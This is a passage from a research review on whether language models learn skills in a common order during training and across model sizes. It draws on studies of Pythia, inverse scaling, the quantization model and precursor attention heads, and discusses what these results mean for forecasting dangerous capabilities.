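The earlier experiment with addition showed that two runs of the same model can differ through chance alone. If chance changed the order of skills much, agreement between different models would be hard to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much runs differ, using ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

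Average accuracy on standard benchmarks followed nearly the same path in every run of a given size. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. The timing was similar across sizes. The models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and their answers to multiple-choice questions began to improve around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. From about that point, it also became easier to extract information about parts of speech, sentence structure and topic from the models' internal states, though this improvement had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

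The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they are identical. Kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where a model picks each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 63 percent of the questions. Success on a single question can therefore be hard to predict even when the benchmark average is very predictable. This is a problem for forecasting if the dangerous task is more like a single hard question than an average over hundreds.

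Models can also lose skills. In most of the smaller Pythia models, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of small networks. An acquisition time marks only when a model first passes a test, so it misses these later losses. In 2024, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked predictions of individual words in five training runs of a small model and found that it learned frequent words earlier and was less likely to forget them.

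Chang, Tu and Bergen also found that the model's predictions changed in a regular order. Early in training, its probabilities resembled the frequencies of single words. They later came closer to the frequencies of word pairs, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether this order holds more widely. It examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using tens of thousands of words in natural sentences that none of the models had trained on.

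The same progression appeared in all the models. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of them themselves, six for each of three designs: the transformer, which nearly all well-known language models use, and two alternatives called Mamba and RWKV. These 18 models received the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of them gave to the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when their designs differed. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text together explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions.

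This is stronger agreement than Liu and colleagues found for skills, but it concerns word prediction in general. Most words in ordinary text are easy to predict from frequency and the few words before them, so two models could agree closely on nearly all of them and still differ on the rare words that depend on arithmetic or specialist knowledge.

The order of the training data seems to have little effect on the broadest stages of learning. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models on the same text, either shuffled or sorted by a measure of its vocabulary, such as the age at which people usually learn the words. They used a statistical model to divide each run into stages based on 14 measurements of the network's parameters. Every ordering produced the same sequence of stages, though the time spent in each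 differed. But there were only five possible stages, and a language model could learn dozens of skills in any order within one of them.

### Mathematics and the school curriculum

In mathematics, the order in which models acquire skills can be compared with a school curriculum that long predates language models. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated 4,900 problems covering 44 skills in the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use. The skills range from comparing numbers up to 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of linear equations in eighth grade. They tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B to see when each skill developed, and later did the same with OLMo models.

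*Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an account of this work by Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, reports that the models tended to learn skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra. They did so even though the mathematics in their training data was in no particular order. Ai2 does not give the size of the correlation.

Results for finished models give a rough idea of how close the match might be. Mishra and colleagues report accuracy by school grade, averaged over more than 20 models. The order of the nine grades from easiest to hardest for the models has a correlation of about 0.88 with the order in which children reach them. But models did better on sixth-grade problems (78 percent) than on fourth-grade (70 percent) or fifth-grade ones (59 percent), and slightly worse on kindergarten problems than on first-grade ones.

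This result is encouraging for forecasting because the curriculum, which reflects teachers' judgement of what is hard, predicts the broad order without using data from any model. It would have been wrong about sixth grade, though, even though a grade is a coarse unit that averages over several skills. Dangerous capabilities also have no agreed curriculum. The closest equivalent might be the order in which security researchers or virologists learn their skills, but nobody has shown that models follow it.

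### The order in which internal features form

Researchers have also looked for an order in how a network's internal features form. They use methods that break a model's internal activity into these features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a grammatical role. If features formed in a regular order before the skills that use them, they could give earlier warning of those skills than test scores do.

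In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features across checkpoints and found that most began to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They connect this to a two-stage account of learning, in which a model first learns the statistics of the text and then develops features. They also traced causal links from features to performance on particular tasks, which an early-warning method would need.

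*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found an even more uneven pattern, with the rate of new features falling about fortyfold in the first 1 percent of training. By then, researchers could already identify most of the features the model would organise itself around, although it could not yet predict text reliably. Features that appeared later tended to matter less.

Models keep changing internally after their scores level off, however. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia and found that early features detected a specific piece of a word, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to whole grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy on the related grammar tests had stopped improving. A new feature may only change how the model does something it could already do, so it is not a reliable sign that a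 new skill is about to appear.

All three studies support the view that models generally learn simple features before complex ones. None gives a fixed order of features that could be matched to a list of skills, so for now the studies are of little help in forecasting which skill comes next.

### From single words to frontier capabilities

There is good evidence that language models of up to about 13 billion parameters acquire broad groups of simple skills in a common order during pretraining. The evidence comes from several research teams and methods, and the order holds across different data, model designs and random starting points. Within each group of skills, the order is either unknown or only weakly shared across models.

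Frontier models are trained with far more computation than the models in these studies. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest run that Liu and colleagues followed had used roughly 8 × 10^22 operations after a trillion tokens. The largest runs today have probably used over a thousand times as many. Developers also train frontier models extensively with reinforcement learning and give them tools, and none of these studies followed the order of skills through that stage.

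The tasks are even less like dangerous capabilities. In one of the harder arithmetic problems in the set, the model must start with 10, subtract 3 and multiply by 4. An attack on a computer network may take hundreds of steps, with choices between several routes and chances to recover from mistakes. Such capabilities might also appear in a regular order, but a high correlation on tasks such as plurals, translations and capital cities is weak evidence that they do.

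Forecasters are interested in tasks that the best model cannot do yet. In the study by Liu and colleagues, these correspond to the reversed-word composites. The ranking ties those composites for last place, so forecasters can't use it to predict which one a stronger model would learn first.

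## Whether larger models follow the same order as smaller ones

A forecast about the next model depends on the order in which skills appear across successive finished models. This order, which also underlies the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described, can differ from the order in which a single model acquires skills during training.

Suppose translation takes a lot of training but even a small network can learn it, while multiplication needs a large network but little training. A large model would then learn to multiply before it learned to translate. But in a series of fully trained models of increasing size, translation would appear first, because even the small ones could translate.

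### Loss as a common clock

The best reason to expect the two orders to match is that both may depend on the loss. Suppose that a model has skill i whenever its loss is at or below some level L_i, whatever the model's size. Since the loss falls during training, every model acquires its skills in the same order, starting with the skill whose L_i is highest. Larger models reach a lower loss by the end of training, so they finish with all the skills of smaller models, and possibly more.

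*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had the same loss. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench also followed loss closely, and size made little further difference.

The researchers also tracked individual tokens. If a model with 1.3 billion parameters had stopped improving on a token after the first tenth of training, larger models had generally stopped improving on it too. But smaller models were still improving on tokens where the largest model had stopped. A shared clock would produce this pattern, although most of the tokens where improvement had stopped were easy ones, such as prepositions and punctuation marks.

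In 2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reported similar results for more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On 12 English and Chinese tests, models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. Scores on MMLU and C-Eval began to rise when loss fell to about 2.2, and scores on the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K began to rise at about the same loss. This supports using loss to measure a model's progress, but forecasters can't use it to order these four tests, because scores on all of them begin to rise at about the same point.

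Newer work also suggests that larger models go further along a common path. In the word-prediction study by Michaelov and colleagues, the larger a model was, the further its predictions moved away from simple word frequencies late in training. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested fully trained models on tasks such as finding important customers with urgent support tickets. It reports that weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, while stronger ones mostly failed at working out what the context required. Part of this order comes from the tasks themselves. A model that can't search a customer database never reaches the step that requires common sense, so its failure doesn't show whether it has any.

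Forecasters can directly compare the loss of two models only if both were trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Xia and colleagues found that tasks with sudden jumps improved sharply once the loss fell below about 2.1. The later study's figure of 2.2 comes from different text, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Developers often change their training data between models, so a forecaster would need to measure every model's loss on a common reference text.

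A smooth average can also hide differences between models on individual skills. Xia and colleagues saw much larger fluctuations on individual tasks than in the average of all 74. They also found that small and large models ended up moving in opposite directions on some grammatical but odd text, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Early in training, models of every size gave such text a rising probability. That probability later fell in the larger models but not in the smallest.

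### Skills that get worse with size

A larger model can lack a skill that a smaller one has, so loss does not perfectly predict which skills a model has. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model. In another task, π is redefined as 462 and the model must give its first digit. In every model family, the largest model did worse on this task than the smallest.

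On some of the tasks, larger models seem to have learned an easier skill that leads them to the wrong answer. One question asks whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guess, while larger ones know that a beagle is a dog but overlook the "not", so they score below chance. A model that also handled the "not" would score well, making the curve of score against model size U-shaped. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found this reversal on six of the 11 tasks when it tested even larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the curve for every task was either flat or U-shaped. Extrapolating the downward trends would have given wrong forecasts for at least those six tasks.

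Some U-shaped curves don't break the order of skills. The small models that guessed about beagles never had the skill, so the larger ones didn't lose it. In one of the logic tasks, the right answer was always "Yes". Small models scored close to 100 percent, most larger ones scored close to zero, and then GPT-4 got nearly everything right. The small models may have been biased toward answering "Yes". Ranking this skill by the smallest model that passed would place it far too early.

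Two tasks are a more serious problem, because models do not acquire the skill at one size and keep it at larger sizes. On the redefinition task, small models scored above chance and larger ones did worse. The other task is to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Models improved at this up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse, probably because they had become better at following instructions.

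Much more capable models later made similar mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that excelled at well-known puzzles tended to fail trivial versions of them. They failed even when they could solve differently worded problems with the same logic, so memory of the original puzzle probably interfered.

### Failures on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and the researchers rated each one by how likely people thought an average person would be to get it wrong. Questions people expected to be harder were generally harder for the models too. But GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high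 difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right. The study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, usually in about a minute. By November 2026, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and on average the top five answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries in only 86 percent of the groups. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, while its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent. The margins of error overlap, so this reversal may be due to chance.

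Models that fail questions people find easy could still follow a common order, if they agree with one another about what is hard. Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Across 19 kinds of question, people's accuracy and models' accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three.

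This pattern arises partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Still, forecasters who use human difficulty to estimate where an unsolved task falls in the order could misjudge it, because the models may share an order that people would not guess.

Other results suggest that the order doesn't match well between models either. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual questions. People answered 96 percent of them correctly, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right. If the models shared exactly the same order, GPT-5.5 would have solved every question that a weaker model solved, but the models' correct answers overlapped only weakly. On one task, GPT-5.5 got none of the five questions right while three Claude models got one each. With so few correct answers, lucky guesses could explain much of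 the mismatch.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) found a clearer reversal, in which the wording of the problem affected which model appeared more skilled. They gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about a line of people, then asked about the two at the ends. GPT-4.1 got 93 percent right and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 76 percent. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 71 percent and the smaller model rose to 79. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 78 percent of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. GPT-4.1 regained the lead when the researchers reworded and reordered the statements.

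Reasoning before answering removed most of the errors. On lines of up to 1,024 people, a newer model, GPT-5.4, answered 77 percent of questions correctly without reasoning and 99.9 percent at high effort. With 2,048 people, it still got only 65 percent of the reworded questions right. Some reversals between models may therefore disappear when both reason, but forecasters would have to check this at the difficulty they care about.

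### When a skill depends on luck

Even if wording made no difference, the size at which a skill appears could vary from one training run to the next. The addition experiment described earlier, from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, included 200 runs at each size. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Single-layer networks never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. The skill required a minimum size, but most runs succeeded only at sizes well above it.

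The researchers found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5, reset part of each copy's network at random, and trained the copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the data, some copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the right format, while others reached chance or better. All the copies of a model three times as large scored at about chance or better. These results are mostly evidence about learning a format, and they don't show that knowledge of the subjects is equally random.

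Training loss is a poor predictor of which runs acquire a skill. Across 80 runs, it formed one smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU questions split into separate groups. Two models can therefore have nearly the same training loss even though only one has the skill, which contradicts the idea that all models acquire a skill at the same loss.

So it makes more sense to give each skill a probability at each size. Suppose that a model of the next size has a 70 percent chance of gaining skill A and an independent 40 percent chance of gaining skill B. It then has a 42 percent chance of gaining only A and a 12 percent chance of gaining only B. Even a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly, and so picked A, would be wrong in 22 percent of the runs that gain just one skill. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a frontier model, because training many copies would cost too much.

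Random differences between training runs can also produce a U-shaped curve. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as models grew over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. All these experiments used small or partly reset models, though, and van der Wal and colleagues found that repeated runs of Pythia had very similar benchmark averages. Randomness probably matters most for narrow skills that a model is only just large enough to learn, which are also the skills whose arrival a forecaster wants to predict.

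### Counting violations of a perfect order

If tasks had a perfect order, any model that passed one task would also pass every easier one. This pattern is called a Guttman scale, and researchers can check how closely real models fit it by counting violations. The table gives invented results for four models, with tasks listed from easiest to hardest in an order that researchers fixed in advance using earlier models. Choosing the order that best fit these four models would make violations look rarer than they are.

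| Model, smallest to largest | Copying a word | Forming a plural | Translating a word | Multiplying | Comparisons | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 3 | 0 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | fail | 4 | 1 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 4 | 0 |
| D | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 | 0 |

A pair of tasks is informative only if the model passes one and fails the other, so the count includes only those pairs. A violation occurs when the model passes the harder task and fails the easier one, as model B does by passing translation and failing plurals. This is the only violation in 14 comparisons, a rate of 7 percent, whereas random results would give about 50 percent. There is also an irregularity within the translation column, where model C fails although the smaller model B passes.

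The 7 percent violation rate, one of 14 comparisons, makes the order look more reliable than it is. No model can multiply, so none of the eight comparisons with multiplication could have been a violation. All four models can copy, which rules out violations in another four. Of the remaining two comparisons, both between plurals and translation, one is a violation. Researchers should report the share of violations separately for tasks that some models pass and others fail.

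How many violations a forecaster can tolerate depends on the number of candidates for the next skill. Let v be the share of violations among those candidates. With two candidates, the forecast is wrong with probability v, so a forecaster who wants to be right 80 percent of the time can accept 20 percent. With k candidates, the forecaster has to place the right one ahead of k − 1 others. If mistakes are independent, the chance of doing so is

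(1 − v)^(k − 1)

For this chance to stay at 80 percent, v can be at most about 11 percent with three candidates, 5 percent with five and 2 percent with ten. The true limits are probably a little looser, because mistakes about the same skill tend to occur together. The simple skills that Liu and colleagues studied are far from meeting these limits. By the earlier estimate, about 19 percent of all pairs and close to half of neighbouring pairs changed order between two models. The share of all pairs was higher between the smallest and the largest model.

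A safety team could use the order more modestly, by treating an easier skill as a warning that a dangerous capability is near. If one in ten models with the dangerous capability lacked the easier skill, a team that waited for that skill before testing for the capability would miss those models. If the team watched for three such skills and tested when any of them appeared, it would miss only one dangerous model in a thousand, provided the skills were independent. They may not be, since a developer who trained a model intensively on the dangerous task alone could make it skip all three.

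## Why there might be a common order, and what would change it

An order shared by past models reliably predicts the next model's order only if its causes still apply. Researchers have proposed that a model may first learn the skills used most often in its training text, the skills with the simplest solutions, or the skills that other skills depend on. All three causes could operate at once, but a change in the training data would upset an order based on frequency much more easily than one based on prerequisites.

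### Frequent skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how the loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Their theory makes three assumptions. Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn these units in order of usefulness, starting with the ones that text calls for most often. And the frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of predictions that use the kth most common skill is

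p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that a prediction costs b in loss before the network has the skill it needs, and a afterwards. A network with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + C/n^α

where C is another constant. This has the same form as a scaling law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size and the loss falls as a power of that size.

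The network still learns each skill in a single jump, but the jumps are too small to see. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, learning the 1,000th skill removes about 0.008 percent of the loss that better prediction could still remove.

To get dates as well as an order, the theory assumes that a network must meet a skill a fixed number of times before learning it. Let that number be 1,000. If skill A occurs in one document in 10,000 and skill B in one in 20,000, the network learns A after 10 million documents and B after 20 million. Now suppose that the developer triples the amount of text from the source that supplies B. Skill B occurs in three documents in 20,000, and the network learns it after about 6.7 million documents, before A. (The extra text hardly dilutes A as long as the source is a small part of the whole.)

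Rare skills are much easier to reorder than common ones, because their frequencies are closer together. With an α of 0.083, 10 percent more text for the 1,000th most common skill would move it ahead of 84 others. The same increase for the tenth would not move it past the ninth. If the theory is right, the order is least stable among the rare skills that models learn last, which are the ones forecasters care about.

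Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. But the subtasks were designed to be equally hard, so little except frequency could have determined the order. The skills needed to predict ordinary text vary widely in difficulty.

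The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes instead of one. This may be because each token draws on several skills, or because learning doesn't come in discrete units. The researchers say their assumption that it does is probably their riskiest.

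*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a separate reason to doubt the dates. It points out that the theory makes learning time inversely proportional to frequency, and that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training continues. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, and finishing one starts the next. A forecaster could have the right order under both theories and still get the dates badly wrong.

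Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help a model predict the training text. This is harder than counting documents on a topic. For example, a news story about a hacked company mentions a software flaw, but a model can predict nearly every word of the story without knowing how to find such a flaw.

### Simple solutions first

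Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because some skills take more training to learn than others that are equally common. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in whatever direction most reduces the loss. Networks trained this way often find simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the mathematics for an especially simple kind of network in 2014. These linear networks only multiply and add. The relation between their inputs and the correct outputs splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If the parameters start out very small, the part of the network that handles a pattern grows in proportion to e^(st), where t is training time. Starting from size ε, it reaches full size at about

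t = ln(1/ε)/s

If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and the part of the network for each starts at size 0.001, the network learns the stronger pattern at about time 3.5, when the part for the weaker one has grown only to 0.03. It learns the weaker pattern at about 6.9, and the loss barely moves in between. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often it occurs in the data, so even here a developer could change the order by changing the text.

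*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this account to other designs, including a simplified version of the attention used in language models. During each plateau in the loss, the network does only what a smaller network could do. It then starts using one or a few more units, which can be neurons or attention heads, and moves to a more complex solution, meaning one that needs more units.

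In the attention networks, a head's growth rate rises roughly with the square of its size, so whichever head happens to start largest outgrows the others. Adding heads narrows the gaps between their starting sizes and shortens the plateaus. Chance can therefore change the timing from run to run, though it doesn't necessarily change what the first head learns.

The stages fade if the parameters start out large and random. In linear networks, they also merge if all the patterns are equally strong, because the network then learns them all at once. Language models have dozens of layers, but Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of learning only in networks with two. Their simulations of some deeper networks show similar stages.

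A bigger obstacle for forecasting is that nobody has counted how many attention heads a model needs to translate a word or subtract two numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that such definitions of simplicity can't rank tasks by complexity. The theory fits the observation that models match the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences, but it can't predict the order of the 91 tasks.

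The order also depends on whether the data reward partial solutions. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this with the leap, the largest number of new inputs that a network must work out at once. Suppose that each of d inputs is +1 or −1. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, knowing one or two of the three inputs gives no information about the answer, so the leap is 3. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can get part of the answer from x₁, then add x₂ and x₃ one at a time, so the leap is 1. The paper conjectures that learning time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), and proves a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, that is about 1,000,000 for the first target and 10,000 for the second, even though the second includes x₁x₂x₃ as a term. A language model may therefore learn a hard skill much sooner if its training text also rewards the parts of that skill.

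### Prerequisites first

An order based on prerequisites would be the most useful to a forecaster. If one skill cannot work without another, no change in the data can make it appear first. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes this in a mathematical model where a network acquires a skill only after learning all its prerequisites and at least one related concept. Real models follow prerequisites less strictly, since some composite tasks appeared before their parts.

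Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) looked for prerequisites experimentally in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They drew a graph that links skill A to skill B if a model trained half on A and half on B reaches a set loss on B with no more data in total than a model trained only on B. In one test, a small model was given chains of statements, each setting one letter to the same value as another or to the opposite value. It learned to work out the third letter in 36 percent fewer training steps when it also practised on the first two. In another test, a model learning to write questions in Spanish did better when three quarters of its practice was on writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages.

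These links show that one skill helps with another, but not that it has to come first. In three-digit addition, a model learned the last digit of the answer in 32 percent fewer steps when it also practised on the tens digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. The tens digit can depend on the last digit, since it may need a carry.

The graph also changes with how researchers divide up the data. Chen and colleagues found 43 percent of the possible links between task categories in one collection, 97 percent between instruction types in another, and 4 percent between sources of legal text. A graph gives no order if everything helps everything else or if it has almost no links.

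Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the scaling law to explain how models become able to combine skills. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills drawn at random. Suppose that a larger model makes half as many errors as a smaller one. If researchers join the texts in pairs, the larger model makes errors on about the same share of pairs as the smaller model did on single texts. Each pair uses twice as many skills, so the theory's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills.

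Arora and Goyal use a scaling law in which making both the model and its dataset ten times as large roughly halves the reducible loss. A model that is reasonably good at single skills should therefore be about as good at pairs after a tenfold increase, and at sets of four after a hundredfold increase. These are minimum gains, so combinations could come sooner. There are over 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, far too many for the training text to include them all, so the model must be combining skills that never appeared together in its training.

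This would explain why composite skills usually appear soon after their parts. But the theory treats domains such as mathematics, science and programming as separate clusters of text, and Arora and Goyal say it can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one. It gives no reason to expect combinations of programming skills to appear before combinations of biology skills, or the reverse.

### Forecasting a skill from its precursor

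Researchers have identified what one skill depends on inside the network. If a text mentions "Clarissa Dalloway" and later repeats "Clarissa", most language models will predict "Dalloway". A common mechanism for this kind of copying uses two attention heads in different layers. The first adds a record of the previous token to each token. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. The second head needs these records, so it can't do this until the first head works.

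Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether activity in the first head predicts when a model will learn to copy. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language that contained repeated passages, changing only the random starting conditions. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first head passed a set level of activity a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15 percent of the training run, and the two times had a rank correlation of 0.977.

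A rule based on the loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the models equally well. But it gave only 50 steps of notice, because it was detecting the skill as it arrived. A high rank correlation therefore isn't enough to make a signal useful as a warning.

The models were similar enough that predicting step 6,525 for all of them would have been off by at most 875 steps. Using the precursor narrowed this to about 150 steps either way. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models. The forecast interval contained the correct step for all ten models in a wider design trained with less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

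Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy, to see whether the rule would raise false alarms. He trained ten on the original language with the repetition removed, and gave the other five only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms. Howe had expected the first head, which looks at the previous token, to form in the ten anyway, but looking at the previous token didn't help without repetition, so the models didn't learn to do it.

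Then he designed a language in which looking at the previous token helped for a reason unrelated to copying. He trained ten more models that could not learn to copy, and this time all ten set off the alarm. A combined rule that required both the active head and early signs of copying in the model's output removed all ten false alarms. In ten models that could learn to copy in this language, the rule ordered all the arrival times correctly and gave a median of 1,900 steps of notice.

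This way of copying requires the precursor, but a model that has the precursor won't necessarily learn to copy, because copying must also be useful on the training data. A safety team that used a single precursor to forecast a dangerous capability would have the same problem, since a component that supports an attack may also be useful for ordinary programming.

The 975-step gap depended on the training settings. Halving either the size of each parameter update or the amount of text used per update more than doubled the gap. But the alarm came at a fairly constant proportion of the way to the skill, about 84 percent across 80 models. A rule based on this proportion was right for all five models in another blind test, so a precursor could forecast when the skill would appear even when training ran slower than usual.

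Howe found the same sequence in public models trained on ordinary text. After a billion tokens, OLMo-2 had the first head but could not yet copy in this way. That head also appeared before copying in Pythia and the original OLMo. These models can't be used to test the forecasts, because all the Pythia models he examined learned to copy at about the same token count.

This is the best evidence that a prerequisite can produce a common order, but it concerns one simple skill in small networks. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. A developer also trains a frontier model only once, so there are no 30 copies to set the interval and no blocked models to check for false alarms.

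### What happens when the text changes

If frequency matters, models trained on different mixtures of text should learn skills in different orders. The orders do differ, but only moderately. Amber's order has a correlation of 0.87 with that of Crystal, which was trained on more code, so by the conversion used earlier, about 84 percent of pairs of skills keep their order. Crystal's order correlates more strongly with those of the two OLMo models of similar size (0.92 with both) than Amber's does (0.88 and 0.83).

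The accuracies that Mishra and colleagues report allow a more controlled comparison. Llemma 34B's developers made it by training CodeLlama 34B further, mostly on mathematical and scientific text. This raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on eighth-grade problems but only 2 points on first-grade ones. Yet only kindergarten and second grade swapped places in the ranking of the nine grades from easiest to hardest. If other subjects behave the same way, a developer's choice of data will affect the order between subjects more than the order within them.

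The order of the training text can affect how well a model learns some skills, even when the content stays the same. Elgaar and Amiri found the same broad stages of learning however they sorted the text, but some grammar skills ended up better or worse. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least two" by about 14 points on average compared with shuffled text. Sorting by the variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points, though the largest model, at 410 million parameters, did not improve. The researchers suggest that sorting by word frequency hurt accuracy because it put a lot of code and templated text at the start, when the models would otherwise have been learning from ordinary sentences.

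A developer can also choose an order. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) set a target for each of five question-answering skills. While training a 70-million-parameter model, they kept shifting the training mix towards whichever skill was furthest from its target. They then replayed the sequence of mixes on a 12-billion-parameter model, after three rounds of even training to find the right starting point. All eight large models reached every target, using 39 percent fewer tokens in total than models that divided their training evenly. In a similar experiment with academic subjects, most of the saving disappeared when the researchers reversed the sequence or blended it into one constant mix.

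A small model and one about 170 times as large benefited from extra help with the same skills in a similar order. This supports a shared order of difficulty, although the sequence is an efficient order for teaching the skills, not the order in which the models would have learned them unaided. The result also shows how easily a developer can get a model to learn a lagging skill sooner.

Data used before ordinary pretraining can also have lasting effects. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, made up of step-by-step derivations in symbols, with no English. They then replaced the model's vocabulary and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

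A model trained on logic as well as web text reached an average accuracy of 80 percent on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than a model trained without the logic. By the end, it scored 87.4 percent and the other model 77.3. Its lead over the best competing model was clearest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. Improvement can change the order of skills if it is uneven across tasks, but the averages don't show how many tasks changed places.

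A third model was trained first on nested brackets instead of logic. It ended with the same loss on held-out web text as the logic model, to three decimal places, but scored only 80.3 percent on the 17 tasks. This suggests that loss is not a reliable measure for comparing progress across models, since models with the same loss can differ in skill. The choice of tasks may favour the two models with symbolic training over the ordinary one, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of those two reached 80 percent, but that doesn't explain the gap between the logic and bracket models.

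### Choosing what to improve after pretraining

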